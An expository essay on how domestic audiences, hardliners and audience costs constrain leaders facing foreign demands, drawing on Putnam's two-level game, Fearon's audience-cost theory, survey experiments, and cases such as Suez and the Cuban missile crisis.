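# Domestic audiences and hardliners as a constraint on leaders' concessions to foreign demands

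## How can people at home stop a leader from conceding abroad?

Governments often demand that other governments change their behaviour, for example by stopping uranium enrichment, withdrawing troops, opening a market or cutting an arsenal. The state that makes such a demand, and backs it with threats, sanctions or force, is the coercer. The state under pressure, or its leader, is the target. A concession is anything the target gives up to meet the demand, whether by signing an agreement or by complying with one.

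A foreign demand can fail even when the target's leader would privately accept it, because people at home can punish the leader for conceding. This domestic audience includes voters, legislators, party elites, generals, clerics, and industries with money at stake. Hardliners are members of that audience who oppose concessions and can make them politically harder for the leader. Political scientist Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) mentions an example from around 1970, when Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, made President Richard Nixon a promise during a dispute over textiles and then could not keep it. The promise may have been sincere, but Sato could not fulfill it on his own.

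### Who can punish a leader

Even in a democracy, a group much smaller than the electorate decides many foreign questions. An American president needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, so 34 of the 100 senators can block one. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, studied four arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow. They describe presidents courting the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, and a few defence specialists in the Senate whose lead other senators followed. Voters played little part. Just before the Senate voted on New START, a 2010 treaty that limits American and Russian nuclear warheads, 83 percent of Americans said in a poll that they had heard little or nothing about it.

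The leader of a one-party state doesn't face competitive elections but may answer to senior party colleagues, generals and security chiefs. The extent of this accountability varies considerably between dictators. *To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien 2025) contrasts these elites with voters, who know less than their leader about the outside world. Senior figures in these regimes tend to have long experience of foreign affairs, and the leader often depends on them for information. An explanation for a concession that would satisfy the public may therefore fail to persuade them.

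Iran, a clerical state since 1979, combines the two patterns. Voters choose a president, whose ministers usually conduct negotiations, but a council of clerics and jurists vets the candidates first. A Supreme Leader, by law a senior cleric, makes the final decisions on foreign policy. Parliament and the Revolutionary Guards, a military force separate from the regular army, can each obstruct a deal. Putnam describes one Iranian case, from the 1980s, in which American and Iranian officials secretly negotiated an exchange of arms for hostages. Both governments seem to have wanted the deal, but the talks collapsed as soon as they became public and other people in each country could object.

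Scholars disagree about how much the type of regime matters. Hyde and Saunders (2020), in *Recapturing Regime Type in International Relations*, conclude from recent research that autocrats can often end up about as constrained at home as democratic leaders. Goldfien thinks autocrats have more freedom, at least when they seek peace with a rival, because no public can vote them out. His examples are Mikhail Gorbachev, who wound down the Cold War with Ronald Reagan, and Anwar Sadat of Egypt, who made peace with Israel. But autocrats may still be in danger after making such deals. Islamist soldiers shot Sadat dead in 1981, and hardline Soviet officials tried to overthrow Gorbachev in 1991, though neither attack was about foreign policy alone.

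### Bargaining at two tables

In Putnam's model, the two-level game, a leader sits at two tables. Foreign leaders sit at the international table, and legislators, party figures, agency heads, interest groups and the leader's own advisers sit at the domestic one. The leader can talk somewhat differently at each table, but the outcome is the same for both. In a dispute over missiles, for example, the missiles either leave or stay. A move that makes good sense at one table can be ruinous at the other.

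In international bargaining, negotiators first reach a tentative agreement, and people at home then accept or reject it. Putnam calls this acceptance ratification, by which he means any decision at home that a deal needs before it can take effect. A Senate vote counts, and so does labour unions' cooperation with an austerity programme that their government has negotiated with the International Monetary Fund (IMF). If the unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed, even though nobody voted. In Japan in 1930, the prevailing reading of the constitution gave the military a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty. *Two-Level Games in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Heldt and Mello 2018), a review of three decades of work on the model, counts public approval ratings among the informal forms of ratification.

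Both countries must accept the same agreement, so people at home can only approve or reject it. Any amendment would have to be negotiated again with the other side. A hardliner therefore has to compare the deal on offer with no deal, rather than with a better deal that the other country would not sign.

The win-set is the set of all agreements that would win acceptance at home. A deal is possible only where the win-sets of the two countries overlap, so the wider each one is, the better the odds. Before the Falklands war of 1982, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements over the islands, and one capital or the other rejected each of them for domestic reasons. Once it was clear that the win-sets did not overlap at all, Putnam writes, war became virtually inevitable. (A narrow win-set also has its uses, because a negotiator can plead it to extract better terms.)

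In practice the two stages overlap. Leaders sound out people at home before they negotiate, and they drop ideas they expect those people to reject. The domestic audience may therefore have its largest effect by keeping leaders from making some offers at all, which makes the constraint hard to measure from the record of negotiations.

The model also includes two ways of breaking a promise. In voluntary defection, a leader who could keep the agreement chooses to cheat. In involuntary defection, the leader wants to comply but domestic actors prevent it, as happened to Sato. Similarly, Congress blocked American negotiators after the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s by failing to ratify their agreement to abolish the American Selling Price, a customs rule.

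A coercer needs different remedies for a leader who intends to cheat and one who lacks the votes to keep a promise. The threat of retaliation may deter the first but do very little to move the second, who would benefit more from help in winning votes. The two cases can be hard to tell apart, since a leader who has decided to cheat has good reason to blame parliament. A coercer who even suspects that the target can't deliver will value the promise less and ask for more in exchange.

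### What widens or narrows the win-set

The less people at home would lose without a deal, the fewer deals they will accept. Sanctions and threats are meant to raise that loss, but they have to hurt the right people. Putnam advised aiming trade retaliation at the uncommitted, since free-traders already agree and confirmed protectionists will not move. By the same reasoning, a sanction that ruins a country's importers but doesn't hurt its generals may not expand the win-set, the range of deals that people at home would accept.

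The effect of domestic opposition also depends on what people disagree about. On some issues they all want roughly the same thing and differ only over how much risk to run for it. For example, no senator opposes an arms treaty because it cuts the other side's missiles too deeply. On these issues, hawks favour force and toughness while doves favour conciliation, and hawkish opposition makes a deal harder to reach. Most coercive demands probably divide people in the target country this way.

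On other issues a deal helps some groups and hurts others, and division at home can then make agreement easier. Putnam illustrates this with two possible deals, A and B. Suppose 45 percent of constituents prefer A and would reject B, another 45 percent prefer B and would reject A, and the remaining 10 percent prefer B but would accept either. Each deal now beats no deal by 55 to 45, so the negotiator can accept whichever one the foreign side will sign. Suppose instead that 90 percent prefer A and would reject B, while the flexible 10 percent stay as they were. Everyone would then vote for A but only 10 percent would vote for B, so the more united country has the smaller win-set.

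When a quiet negotiation becomes a public cause, people who would lose little from its failure join in, and the win-set (the range of agreements that could win approval at home) tends to shrink. Putnam thinks this happened on both sides during the Panama Canal talks of the 1970s, and he cites it as one reason most professional diplomats value secrecy. Woodrow Wilson expected publicity to help him in 1919, when he toured the United States to rouse support for the Treaty of Versailles, but the tour failed.

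Voting rules and political habits also affect which deals a leader can accept. A two-thirds requirement leaves fewer acceptable deals than a simple majority would. Strong party discipline widens the win-set, the range of deals that could win approval at home, because the leader can count on followers to support more of them. The Japanese habit of seeking the broadest possible consensus narrows it. Legislators can change such rules. After the embarrassment over the American Selling Price, Congress passed a 1974 trade law that guaranteed the next agreement an up-or-down vote. The law also set up committees through which industries followed the talks and saw what their demands implied.

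Finally, leaders can enlarge the win-set directly, usually with a side payment, which is something a leader gives domestic opponents in exchange for accepting an agreement. Jimmy Carter's White House offered wavering senators public works projects, among other inducements, during the fight over the Panama Canal Treaty. The coercer can also supply a side payment as part of the deal. In either case, what matters is whether it wins over the people whose votes are missing, not its total value to the country.

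To get New START through the Senate, President Barack Obama promised $80 billion to modernise the American nuclear arsenal, and later in 2010 raised the figure to $85 billion over ten years. According to Kreps and colleagues, this was more than he would have chosen to spend. The money did not win over Jon Kyl of Arizona, the senator he had courted most, who withdrew his support in November. Another conservative Republican, Bob Corker, endorsed the treaty with the same package in place, and the Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26.

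Side payments can also come too late. In 1979 Carter wanted the Senate to approve SALT II, a treaty with the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons. Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat with a strong reputation on defence, asked for real increases in military spending of at least 4 to 5 percent, where Carter had requested 3 percent. Carter resisted in public in July, conceded part of the increase in early October and announced about 4 percent on December 12. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan later that month, and Carter withdrew the treaty, which the Senate never ratified. Kreps and colleagues think approval had still been plausible in November, so the invasion seems to have narrowed the win-set before the extra spending could widen it enough for ratification.

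Popularity can help a leader make concessions, since some people will accept a deal they dislike or do not understand from a leader they trust. But a leader who stirs up the public against a foreign demand to look firmer abroad may later find that the public refuses any compromise. If the leader has also vowed never to yield, conceding carries an audience cost, the domestic penalty for backing down from a public threat or commitment.

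### When foreign pressure changes opinion at home

Putnam introduces the model with the economic summit that Western and Japanese leaders held at Bonn in 1978. The world economy was in trouble after the first oil shock. The Americans wanted Germany and Japan to stimulate their economies to lift growth everywhere, while the Germans complained loudly about American oil imports. At the summit, Chancellor Helmut Schmidt agreed to extra stimulus worth 1 percent of Germany's national product, Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda of Japan pledged new efforts to reach 7 percent growth, and President Carter committed himself to lifting price controls on American oil by the end of 1980. The governments carried out nearly all of these commitments, although Carter's decontrol ran into 1981.

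Putnam observed that each leader had conceded something that a powerful minority in his own government already wanted. In Germany, officials in the Chancellor's Office and the Economics Ministry had argued privately for stimulus but had little hope of overcoming opposition from the Finance Ministry, the junior coalition party and the bankers. Schmidt acted reluctant to the end, and only his closest advisers suspected that he had "let himself be pushed" into a policy he favoured. In Tokyo, the trade ministry and its business allies used American pressure as an argument against the Ministry of Finance. American negotiators occasionally invited their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder on oil.

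Putnam concludes that neither the domestic minorities nor the foreign demands would have been enough alone. The minorities were losing until the summit, and the foreign demands would have failed without them. He admits that it is hard to establish what would have happened without the summit. The order of events gives his conclusion some support. The Germans and Japanese had irrevocably carried out their parts more than six months before Carter acted on oil, so he could have accepted their concessions and reneged. Yet almost nobody in his administration, on either side of the argument over oil prices, treated the Bonn pledge as irrelevant.

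Foreign pressure can shift domestic opinion for or against a deal, an effect Putnam calls reverberation. It helped at Bonn. One German who came to support the stimulus plan late explained that even the Bank for International Settlements, a cautious organisation of central bankers, had supported the idea in the end. Outsiders can also try to win over domestic opponents themselves. In 1977 the IMF's demands for austerity in Italy met strong opposition from unions and left-wing parties, and the Fund's negotiator consulted them directly. He recast the proposal around long-term investment and recovery while keeping the short-term demands, and for a time the Communists supported it.

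Foreign pressure can also cause a backlash. Putnam thought this was less common, simply because governments are likely to avoid public pressure once they see it backfiring, but he expected it more where the audience regards the foreign power as an adversary. That exception matters a great deal for coercion, because most people in a country threatened with sanctions or bombing see the government making the threat as an enemy, whereas the leaders at Bonn were allies discussing economic policy. The model has been applied beyond friendly economic talks. The eleven studies in *Double-Edged Diplomacy*, edited by Evans, Jacobson and Putnam, cover nuclear disarmament and human rights as well as trade. But a threatened country may not contain a minority like the one in Bonn, able to welcome the foreign demand and stay respectable.

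### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a coercer wants another country to limit a weapons programme, on a scale from 0 (no limits) to 100 (a complete ban). Hardliners in the target country will accept limits up to 30, but the coercer requires at least 40. Even skilful diplomats could not reach a deal, because every limit strict enough for the coercer is too strict for the hardliners. Kreps and colleagues have the same condition in their formal model of arms treaties. If the deepest cuts that the pivotal legislator would accept fall short of the foreign state's minimum, both sides cannot approve the same treaty.

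Now the leader offers the hardliners a justification and a side payment. The justification is a public account of why the concession is right, necessary or a success. The side payment might be money for a different weapon that the agreement does not cover. Together they move the hardliners from 30 to 45, so deals from 40 to 45 become possible. The leader may well need both. If the justification alone had moved the hardliners only to 38, the talks would still have failed. The coercer could also have made a deal possible by lowering its demand to 30, and could prevent the new deal by noticing the hardliners' movement and raising its demand to 50.

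A leader concedes if B is greater than p times L, where p is the chance that conceding leads to the leader's removal and L is the loss that removal would bring, in the same units as B. B is the leader's benefit from conceding rather than refusing, which includes escaping whatever the coercer has threatened. If B is 10 and L is 100, the leader concedes when the chance of removal is below 0.10.

| Invented case | B | p | L | p × L | Leader's choice |
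|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardliners angry | 10 | 0.15 | 100 | 15 | Refuse |
| Hardliners partly won over | 10 | 0.08 | 100 | 8 | Concede |
| Harsher threat | 14 | 0.20 | 100 | 20 | Refuse |
| Hardliners angry, removal less painful | 10 | 0.15 | 50 | 7.5 | Concede |

In the third case, the coercer makes refusal more painful, which raises B from 10 to 14. But conceding to an open threat looks like surrender, so hardliners gain support and p rises to 0.20. A leader who already faced angry hardliners goes from 5 points short of conceding to 6. A leader who had partly won the hardliners over and was about to concede would now refuse. Escalation helps the coercer only where it adds more to B than to p times L.

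The fourth case concerns what happens to leaders who lose office. In *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, Debs and Goemans argue that leaders are more willing to concede when the outcome has less effect on their hold on office and when they would suffer less after losing it. They tested this argument on involvement in wars and report that it correctly predicts differences among types of non-democratic regime. In their account, a war's outcome has relatively little effect on whether democratic leaders stay in office, and those who lose office fare relatively well. This complicates the usual view that elected leaders have less freedom to concede. Dictators may face fewer people who can reject a concession, but the consequences for them may be far worse if those people do.

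The win-set and the leader's gamble also interact differently across regimes. Where the law requires a vote, a deal outside the win-set fails however much risk the leader is willing to take. Where ratification is informal, a leader might sign at 42 even though the hardliners' limit is still 30, and accept a higher p. A leader who refuses to concede and then loses a war or bankrupts the country may also lose office, so p should count only the extra risk that conceding brings. If refusing is riskier, p is negative, and fear of losing office becomes a reason to concede.

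### What the model leaves out

The example assumes that hardliners stop at 30 and does not explain why they stop there rather than at 10 or 60. Putnam acknowledges that any two-level account needs a separate theory of domestic politics, and he thinks the framework could work with many of them, from Marxism to the study of rivalry between bureaucracies. The number can also change. If foreign pressure changes what people at home want, an analyst cannot work out the domestic game first and then use the result in the international one. Governments also misread each other's politics. The negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about domestic politics abroad, even though they were friends with every chance to ask, so any figure for the win-set of a closed and hostile leadership will be a guess.

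The win-set also leaves out the leader's own views. Putnam first assumes that a negotiator wants only a deal that constituents will accept, but later drops this assumption as unrealistic. Leaders may want the popularity that a deal brings, a domestic policy that they could not otherwise pass, or what they think is good for the country. They also care about which supporters they would lose over a deal. In the 1970s a Christian Democratic government in West Germany might have been able to ask for American neutron bombs on its soil, but for Schmidt's Social Democrats this was close to impossible. According to Goldfien, peace between rivals requires a leader who is able to deliver it at home and willing to make it abroad, and the win-set covers only the first condition.

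A leader who is unwilling to make a deal can block it even when the domestic audience would have passed it. Putnam cites evidence that perhaps 80 percent of the American public and of the Senate favoured the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 with certain reservations, and that Britain and France could have accepted these. Wilson refused them, telling the French ambassador, "I shall consent to nothing." The treaty then failed in the Senate, but Wilson had turned down the version that people at home would have passed, so its defeat is not a plain case of a domestic audience stopping a leader.

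## What does backing down cost a leader?

How likely a leader is to lose office over a concession depends partly on what the leader has already said in public. A government can quietly drop a demand it made in private, but people at home may remember one it made on television. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) builds a theory of crises on this difference. Most later research on audience costs tests or disputes this argument.

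### How a public threat ties a leader's hands

Fearon models a crisis as a war of attrition, a contest of endurance in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which rises the longer the public confrontation goes on.

Audience costs can change a leader's decision, as an invented example shows. Suppose a leader values a disputed island at 20, but winning it by force would bring losses of 30. Fighting would leave the leader 10 points worse off than giving the island up, so the leader should give it up. But if the leader has publicly threatened war and would suffer an audience cost of 15 for retreating, fighting becomes the smaller loss. A rival who understands this should concede the island. If the audience cost were only 5, the leader would still retreat, and the rival could safely ignore the threat.

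The threat also gives the rival information, because a leader who has no intention of fighting risks an embarrassing retreat by making it. Bluffers should therefore threaten less often than leaders who mean it. But if both leaders make it hard for themselves to back down before either has learned how determined the other is, they may fight a war that neither wanted at the start.

In Fearon's model, the balance of military power has no direct effect on which government backs down in a crisis, because both governments could see the balance beforehand and took it into account when they entered. The outcome depends instead on which leader would suffer more at home for retreating. Fearon expected democracies to back down less often and signal their intentions more clearly as a result. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, add that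 the argument requires a free press, because voters cannot punish a leader for a failure they have not heard about.

It is less clear that foreigners see democracies this way. In *Democratic Reputations in Crises and War*, Renshon, Yarhi-Milo and Kertzer (2023) ran survey experiments on members of Israel's parliament and six national samples in four democracies. Participants thought considerably better of democracies in war than in crises short of war, which suggests that democracies may find it harder to signal resolve than the theory implies.

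The theory also has an unattractive implication, as its critics Snyder and Borghard (2011) point out in *The Cost of Empty Threats*. If it is right, an accountable government could bully others by making belligerent speeches about things it would not otherwise fight for. A target can use the same tactic by vowing never to yield.

### Evidence from survey experiments

Leaders seldom make a clear threat and then abandon it, so much of the evidence comes from surveys about hypothetical crises. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, asked American adults to judge how a president handled one country's invasion of another. In one version the president stayed out. In the others the president threatened to push the invader back, sometimes sent forces, and eventually backed down. Tomz assigned the versions at random, so differences in the answers should come from what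 the president did.

In Tomz's experiment, a president who made a verbal threat and then backed down faced disapproval 16 percentage points higher, and approval 12 points lower, than one who stayed out. Disapproval also rose by 16 points when the president had made a show of force before backing down, by 23 when American troops had fought without casualties, and by 32 when they had suffered some. When Tomz varied the invader's strength, motives and type of government, and the American interests at stake, the rise in disapproval stayed between 16 and 26 points. People who disapproved tended to mention the president's inconsistency, damaged credibility or incompetence.

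These figures combine two kinds of disapproval. Unlike a president who stays out, one who threatens and then retreats has both made a threat and backed down from it. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, call the penalty for the threat a belligerence cost and the penalty for the retreat an inconsistency cost. They think that experiments like Tomz's may overstate how much people care about inconsistency, and that the balance between the two penalties depends on who the leader's supporters are.

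Only the inconsistency cost gives a leader a reason to carry out the threat. The leader incurs the belligerence cost by making the threat, and going to war would not undo it. Comparing backing down with staying out also cannot show that retreat is less popular than fighting, and the threat constrains the leader only if it is. To fill that gap, *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager and Vavreck 2011) measured approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war.

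Later experiments also raise doubts about how much people value consistency for its own sake. In *Promises or Policies*, Chaudoin (2012) tested reactions to a leader breaking a trade agreement. People who already had a view on trade policy reacted little, while those with no view did mind. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs* (2022) reports a summer 2021 repeat of an earlier experiment in which participants had punished leaders both for abandoning a threat and for joining a war they had promised to avoid. This time, participants punished only the abandoned threat. If people simply wanted leaders to keep their word, they should have punished both.

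Competence may matter more than consistency or the nation's reputation. A political scientist who studied the question with Nicholas Sambanis argues this in *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy*, a Duck of Minerva blog post, and concludes that earlier research overestimates audience costs. Americans do seem to penalise a president who threatens and retreats, but the retreat alone probably accounts for less than 16 points. That figure also measures a change in opinion about an imaginary president, not a real leader's chance of losing office.

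### Penalties without free elections

In 2008 the political scientist Jessica Weeks argued that many autocrats face audience costs too. Li and Chen (2018), in *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime*, set out her three conditions: people at home must have a way to punish the leader, they must dislike backing down, and outsiders must be able to see both. In most autocracies the punishment would have to come from the regime's elite, who need a reason to act and a way to act together. They can act together more easily in a ruling party with working committees than under a dictator who personally controls appointments and the secret police.

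Weeks tested the argument on records of military disputes. Countries threatened by a single-party regime were about as likely to respond with military action as countries threatened by a democracy. This suggests that foreign governments took both kinds of threat equally seriously, but it does not show that any party elite punished a leader for bluffing. Gibler and a colleague drew on Weeks's data to study disputes over territory. Where they found a difference between regimes, democracies making a challenge were generally at a disadvantage.

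Li and Chen asked whether Chinese citizens object to broken threats. They surveyed 5,375 adults in three waves in 2014 and 2015, and in the first two waves they gave 3,261 people a Chinese version of Tomz's scenario. A broken verbal threat raised disapproval of the government by 12 points. The rise was a statistically insignificant 5.6 points in the first wave and 14 points in the second.

| Government's action before backing down | Rise in disapproval, United States (Tomz) | Rise in disapproval, China (Li and Chen) |
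|---|---|---|
| Verbal threat | 16 points | 12 points |
| Show of force | 16 points | 7.5 points |
| Use of force, no casualties | 23 points | 6.8 points |
| Use of force, with casualties | 32 points | 13 points |

In the United States, the penalty for backing down grew as the president went further before retreating. In China, it fell when the government had shown or used force, and rose again only after Chinese casualties. Li and Chen suspect that some citizens gave the government credit for showing strength. The extra disapproval in China came mostly from people who would otherwise have been neutral, while approval hardly fell.

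An American scenario about repelling an invader may not suit China, whose government officially opposes intervention. So in the third wave, Li and Chen asked 2,114 people about a United Nations peacekeeping mission. Disapproval rose by 7.3 points when China promised troops and did not send them, and by 10 points when it sent them and withdrew them early. Of the 256 people who disapproved and gave a usable reason, 158 mentioned damage to China's international reputation.

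How this disapproval could affect a Chinese leader is less clear. When Li and Chen asked people who disapproved how they would express it, 52 percent said they would forward posts online, 23 percent would write their own and 24 percent would do nothing. The participants came from an online panel and were younger, better educated and more urban than the country as a whole. Li and Chen argue that the government worries about online anger because it can lead to street protests, but their surveys do not measure how much that worry restrains the government.

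Backing down raised disapproval of the government by 6.3 points among Communist Party members, compared with 11 points among non-members. Li and Chen think this casts some doubt on the idea that regime insiders hold leaders to their word. The result is weak evidence about the elites in Weeks's argument, though, because few party members in an online panel could help remove a leader.

Survey results from ordinary people may still apply to elites. Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, compared 162 pairs of results, each from the same experiment run on political elites and on the public. He found that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions. His result concerns how elites respond to a scenario, but a general who dislikes a concession may be unable to do anything about it.

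### What happened to leaders who retreated

*Accountability of politicians in international crises and the nature of audience cost* notes that penalties for failure in a crisis range from loss of office to death. Debs and Goemans found that, in wars, elected leaders tend to escape the worst of these penalties. For crises short of war, Snyder and Borghard cite a statistical test from 2000 suggesting that audience costs do not add to the punishment of democratic leaders who back down.

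Snyder and Borghard think the Suez crisis of 1956 is the clearest case of a failed ultimatum. After Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the canal, Britain and France secretly arranged for Israel to invade, then gave Egypt 12 hours to pull its troops back and admit British and French forces. When Nasser refused, they bombed Egyptian airfields and landed a small force. But the United States threatened to cut off Britain's access to dollars, and on November 6 Britain and France began to withdraw.

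Neither British Prime Minister Anthony Eden nor French Prime Minister Guy Mollet suffered much for backing down in the 1956 Suez crisis. A few days after the ceasefire, 53 percent of Britons agreed with the way Eden had handled the situation. He resigned in January 1957 for health reasons, although some hawkish Conservatives may have encouraged him to go, and his party won a larger majority in 1959. In France, satisfaction with Mollet rose from 29 percent in July 1956 to 39 percent the following March.

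Snyder and Borghard attribute this to what the two publics had originally wanted. In September, before the crisis came to a head, 49 percent of Britons opposed giving Egypt an ultimatum and 34 percent supported one. When the government abandoned the war, it moved closer to public opinion. The half-hearted operation could be seen as partly carrying out the British and French threat, but Snyder and Borghard found nobody in Britain who argued that it had.

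President Jimmy Carter's handling of Iran did hurt him politically. After students seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, his approval rating rose from 32 to 61 percent, and 65 percent of Americans opposed a rescue attempt. But by January 1980, 58 percent thought he should have taken stronger action. In April he threatened force and attempted a rescue. It failed, and he took no further military action. That November he lost the election to Ronald Reagan, who was more hawkish.

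Snyder and Borghard conclude that voters punished Carter for a weak and incompetent policy rather than for failing to keep his word, as an audience cost would require. The order of events supports this, since the public had turned hawkish before he made his April threats and helped push him into making them. A leader in his position would probably have lost support even without making a threat.

### Why clear historical cases are scarce

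Snyder and Borghard searched the crises since 1945 in which democracies threatened autocracies, and studied in detail the four that looked most favourable to Fearon's argument. The most convincing evidence would have been a public that opposed force before a threat and then punished the leader for not using it. They found no clear case of this. Audience costs played a secondary part in a few crises, and in each of these the public was already hawkish.

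Some scholars doubt that backing down from a threat hurts a leader much at home, and they give several reasons. Leaders like to keep their options open, so they warn of "grave consequences" and leave the details vague. An earlier study of twentieth-century crises, by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, found no threat that committed a leader who was not committed already. Domestic audiences care more about the policy than about whether it matches an earlier speech. Foreign leaders also do not seem to reason as the theory requires, by taking a public threat more seriously because backing down would hurt the leader who made it. During the Suez crisis, Nasser had planned to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war, but he changed his mind after film of a huge anti-war rally in London's Trafalgar Square led him to conclude that the British threat was weak.

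In 2012, the historian Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen crises between great powers and, according to the encyclopedia article *Audience cost*, found no evidence of audience costs in them.

Defenders of the theory reply to historians that if leaders know the public will punish a broken threat, they will avoid making threats they might have to break, so the cases with the highest audience costs will never appear in the record. Kenneth Schultz has called audience costs the "dark matter" of political science for this reason. Snyder and Borghard accept that this selection effect is a problem but think the reply goes too far. The theory requires leaders to run some risk of punishment, and leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, so some of the punishment should be visible.

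In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018) tried to estimate the hidden costs of backing down. They built a model in which leaders foresee the penalty for backing down, and fitted it to monthly records of military disputes from 1993 to 2007. Higher audience costs could make a government more cautious about starting a dispute, because retreat would hurt more, or bolder, because its opponent would expect it to stand firm. They found that the emboldening effect was stronger in 81 percent of country pairs, counting each direction separately, and that audience costs made a government less likely to back down in 78 percent.

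This is useful evidence that audience costs may exist even when there is no record of leaders being punished. But the estimates depend on the model's assumptions about how leaders think, since nobody observed the costs directly. Audience costs could well affect which threats leaders make but rarely decide how a crisis ends. Snyder and Borghard's cases and the selection argument are consistent with that possibility.

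### Accepting a demand and breaking a threat

Nearly all of this evidence concerns leaders who threatened someone and then did not follow through. In Tomz's scenario, the American president made the threat. A leader facing a foreign demand may have threatened nobody and can still lose support at home by conceding.

Fearon separated two costs of backing down. The first is the loss of whatever is in dispute, which is the same however late the leader concedes and however far the crisis has escalated. The second builds up during the crisis and includes audience costs. A leader who hands over an island loses the island in any case, but also incurs audience costs after vowing to defend it. An experiment that compares breaking a threat with staying out measures only the second cost.

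Staying silent does not remove the first cost, and it may not protect the leader's reputation either. Snyder and Borghard found that domestic audiences care about national honour whether or not their leader has made a threat. They cite the strategist Thomas Schelling's observation that someone publicly challenged to a game of chicken is already playing, even if they decline. A state given a public ultimatum is in much the same position.

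A Japanese experiment shows that the two costs can occur together. *To war or not to war* (Nguyen Cao 2025) asked 1,905 Japanese voters to imagine that China had occupied a disputed island, and that their government had taken a tough stance and then backed down. When the government gave no reason, it scored an average of −0.52 on a scale from −2 (strong disapproval) to 2 (strong approval). Several justifications improved the score. Nguyen Cao notes that a government in this position loses territory as well as credibility and honour. The −0.52 reflects all of these losses, so it doesn't show how voters would have rated a government that accepted the loss of the island from the start.

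A coercer's aggressive language can make accepting its demand more politically damaging for the target's leader at home. Matthew Gottfried and Robert Trager asked American adults about a territorial dispute and varied how aggressively the adversary spoke. More aggressive language made people more likely to approve of a successful war and less likely to approve of a peaceful settlement that gave the United States under half of the territory. McManus, in *Aggressive Rhetoric and Effective Coercion*, considers this the strongest evidence so far that tough talk can backfire by making concessions more damaging at home for the other side. A coercer that wants a concession has some reason to ask for it politely, even if the target's leader hasn't vowed to refuse.

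The closest evidence on a public under foreign pressure comes from the trade war between the United States and China. *Harnessing the Masses* (Yue 2021) surveyed more than 3,000 Chinese citizens in August 2018 and January 2019, asking them to judge different ways their government might respond to American tariffs. People supported the government more for standing firm when they thought it improved China's reputation for resolve, and less when they thought it hurt the economy. In August, economic losses influenced their judgements less than a fifth as much as reputation did. By January, after the trade war had fully escalated, economic losses mattered about half as much as reputation, and about equally among people with a more favourable view of the United States. The growing economic losses had made standing firm less popular, even though these citizens still valued a reputation for resisting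 American pressure.

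## Did the Cuban missile crisis bring down Khrushchev?

The people who could remove a Soviet leader did not answer surveys, so surveys can't measure how much they disapproved of one who backed down. Nikita Khrushchev answered mainly to the Presidium, the Communist Party's ruling committee of about a dozen men, and beyond it to the Central Committee, which had about 175 full members. In October 1962 he gave in to an American demand to withdraw Soviet nuclear missiles from Cuba. Almost exactly two years later, those two bodies removed him from office.

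### What each side gave up

On October 22 President John F. Kennedy revealed that the Soviet Union had secretly installed missiles in Cuba and announced a naval blockade of the island. Three days later the Presidium discussed dismantling the missiles if the Americans promised to leave Cuba alone. According to notes of the meeting in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, those who thought this "a correct and reasonable tactic" included Leonid Brezhnev, Mikhail Suslov and Alexei Kosygin, who all later took part in removing Khrushchev.

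Khrushchev made the offer to Kennedy on October 26. The next day he also asked him to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey, a NATO member on the Soviet border. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol* (1962) indicates that this demand was Khrushchev's own idea.

Kennedy publicly accepted only the first offer. That evening he sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to see the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Robert Kennedy warned that events were running out of control and that some American generals were "itching for a fight". He offered a promise not to invade Cuba. When Dobrynin asked about the missiles in Turkey, Robert Kennedy replied that the president could remove them, but needed four or five months and could say nothing in public (*Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry*, 1962).

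Khrushchev announced the withdrawal on October 28. He later gave up Il-28 bombers as well, although he had promised Fidel Castro, Cuba's leader, that they would stay. The Soviets had also promised Castro nearly 100 smaller nuclear weapons, which the Americans did not know about. Khrushchev's envoy, Anastas Mikoyan, decided that leaving them would be a dangerous mistake. The United States lifted the blockade in November, and the last Jupiters left Turkey in April 1963.

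### How Khrushchev claimed a victory

Khrushchev's justification depended on his account of why he had sent the missiles. In *Report given by Nikita Khrushchev to the Supreme Soviet*, Khrushchev (1962) told the Soviet parliament on December 12 that he had sent them to prevent an attack on Cuba. He argued that they had served their purpose, because the Americans had now publicly promised not to attack. He admitted that both sides had made concessions, and told his critics that if Washington had forced him to give way, he had forced Washington to do the same. He compared leaders who refuse all compromise to two billy goats who lock horns on a bridge and fall into the ravine.

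The weakness in this account was that Khrushchev could cite only the pledge, the end of the blockade and the dispersal of the American invasion force. Kennedy had imposed the blockade because of the missiles, so lifting it only restored the earlier situation. The pledge was new, but it was vague and a later president might ignore it, whereas the Soviet Union had shipped its weapons home under American observation. If Khrushchev had been able to mention the Jupiters, he could have described a trade of missiles for missiles.

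Khrushchev hid that trade even from a close ally. On October 30 he told Antonín Novotný, the Czechoslovak Communist leader, "I am of the opinion that we won." The minutes in the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) show that he misled Novotný about Turkey, saying he had dropped the demand and settled for the pledge on Cuba.

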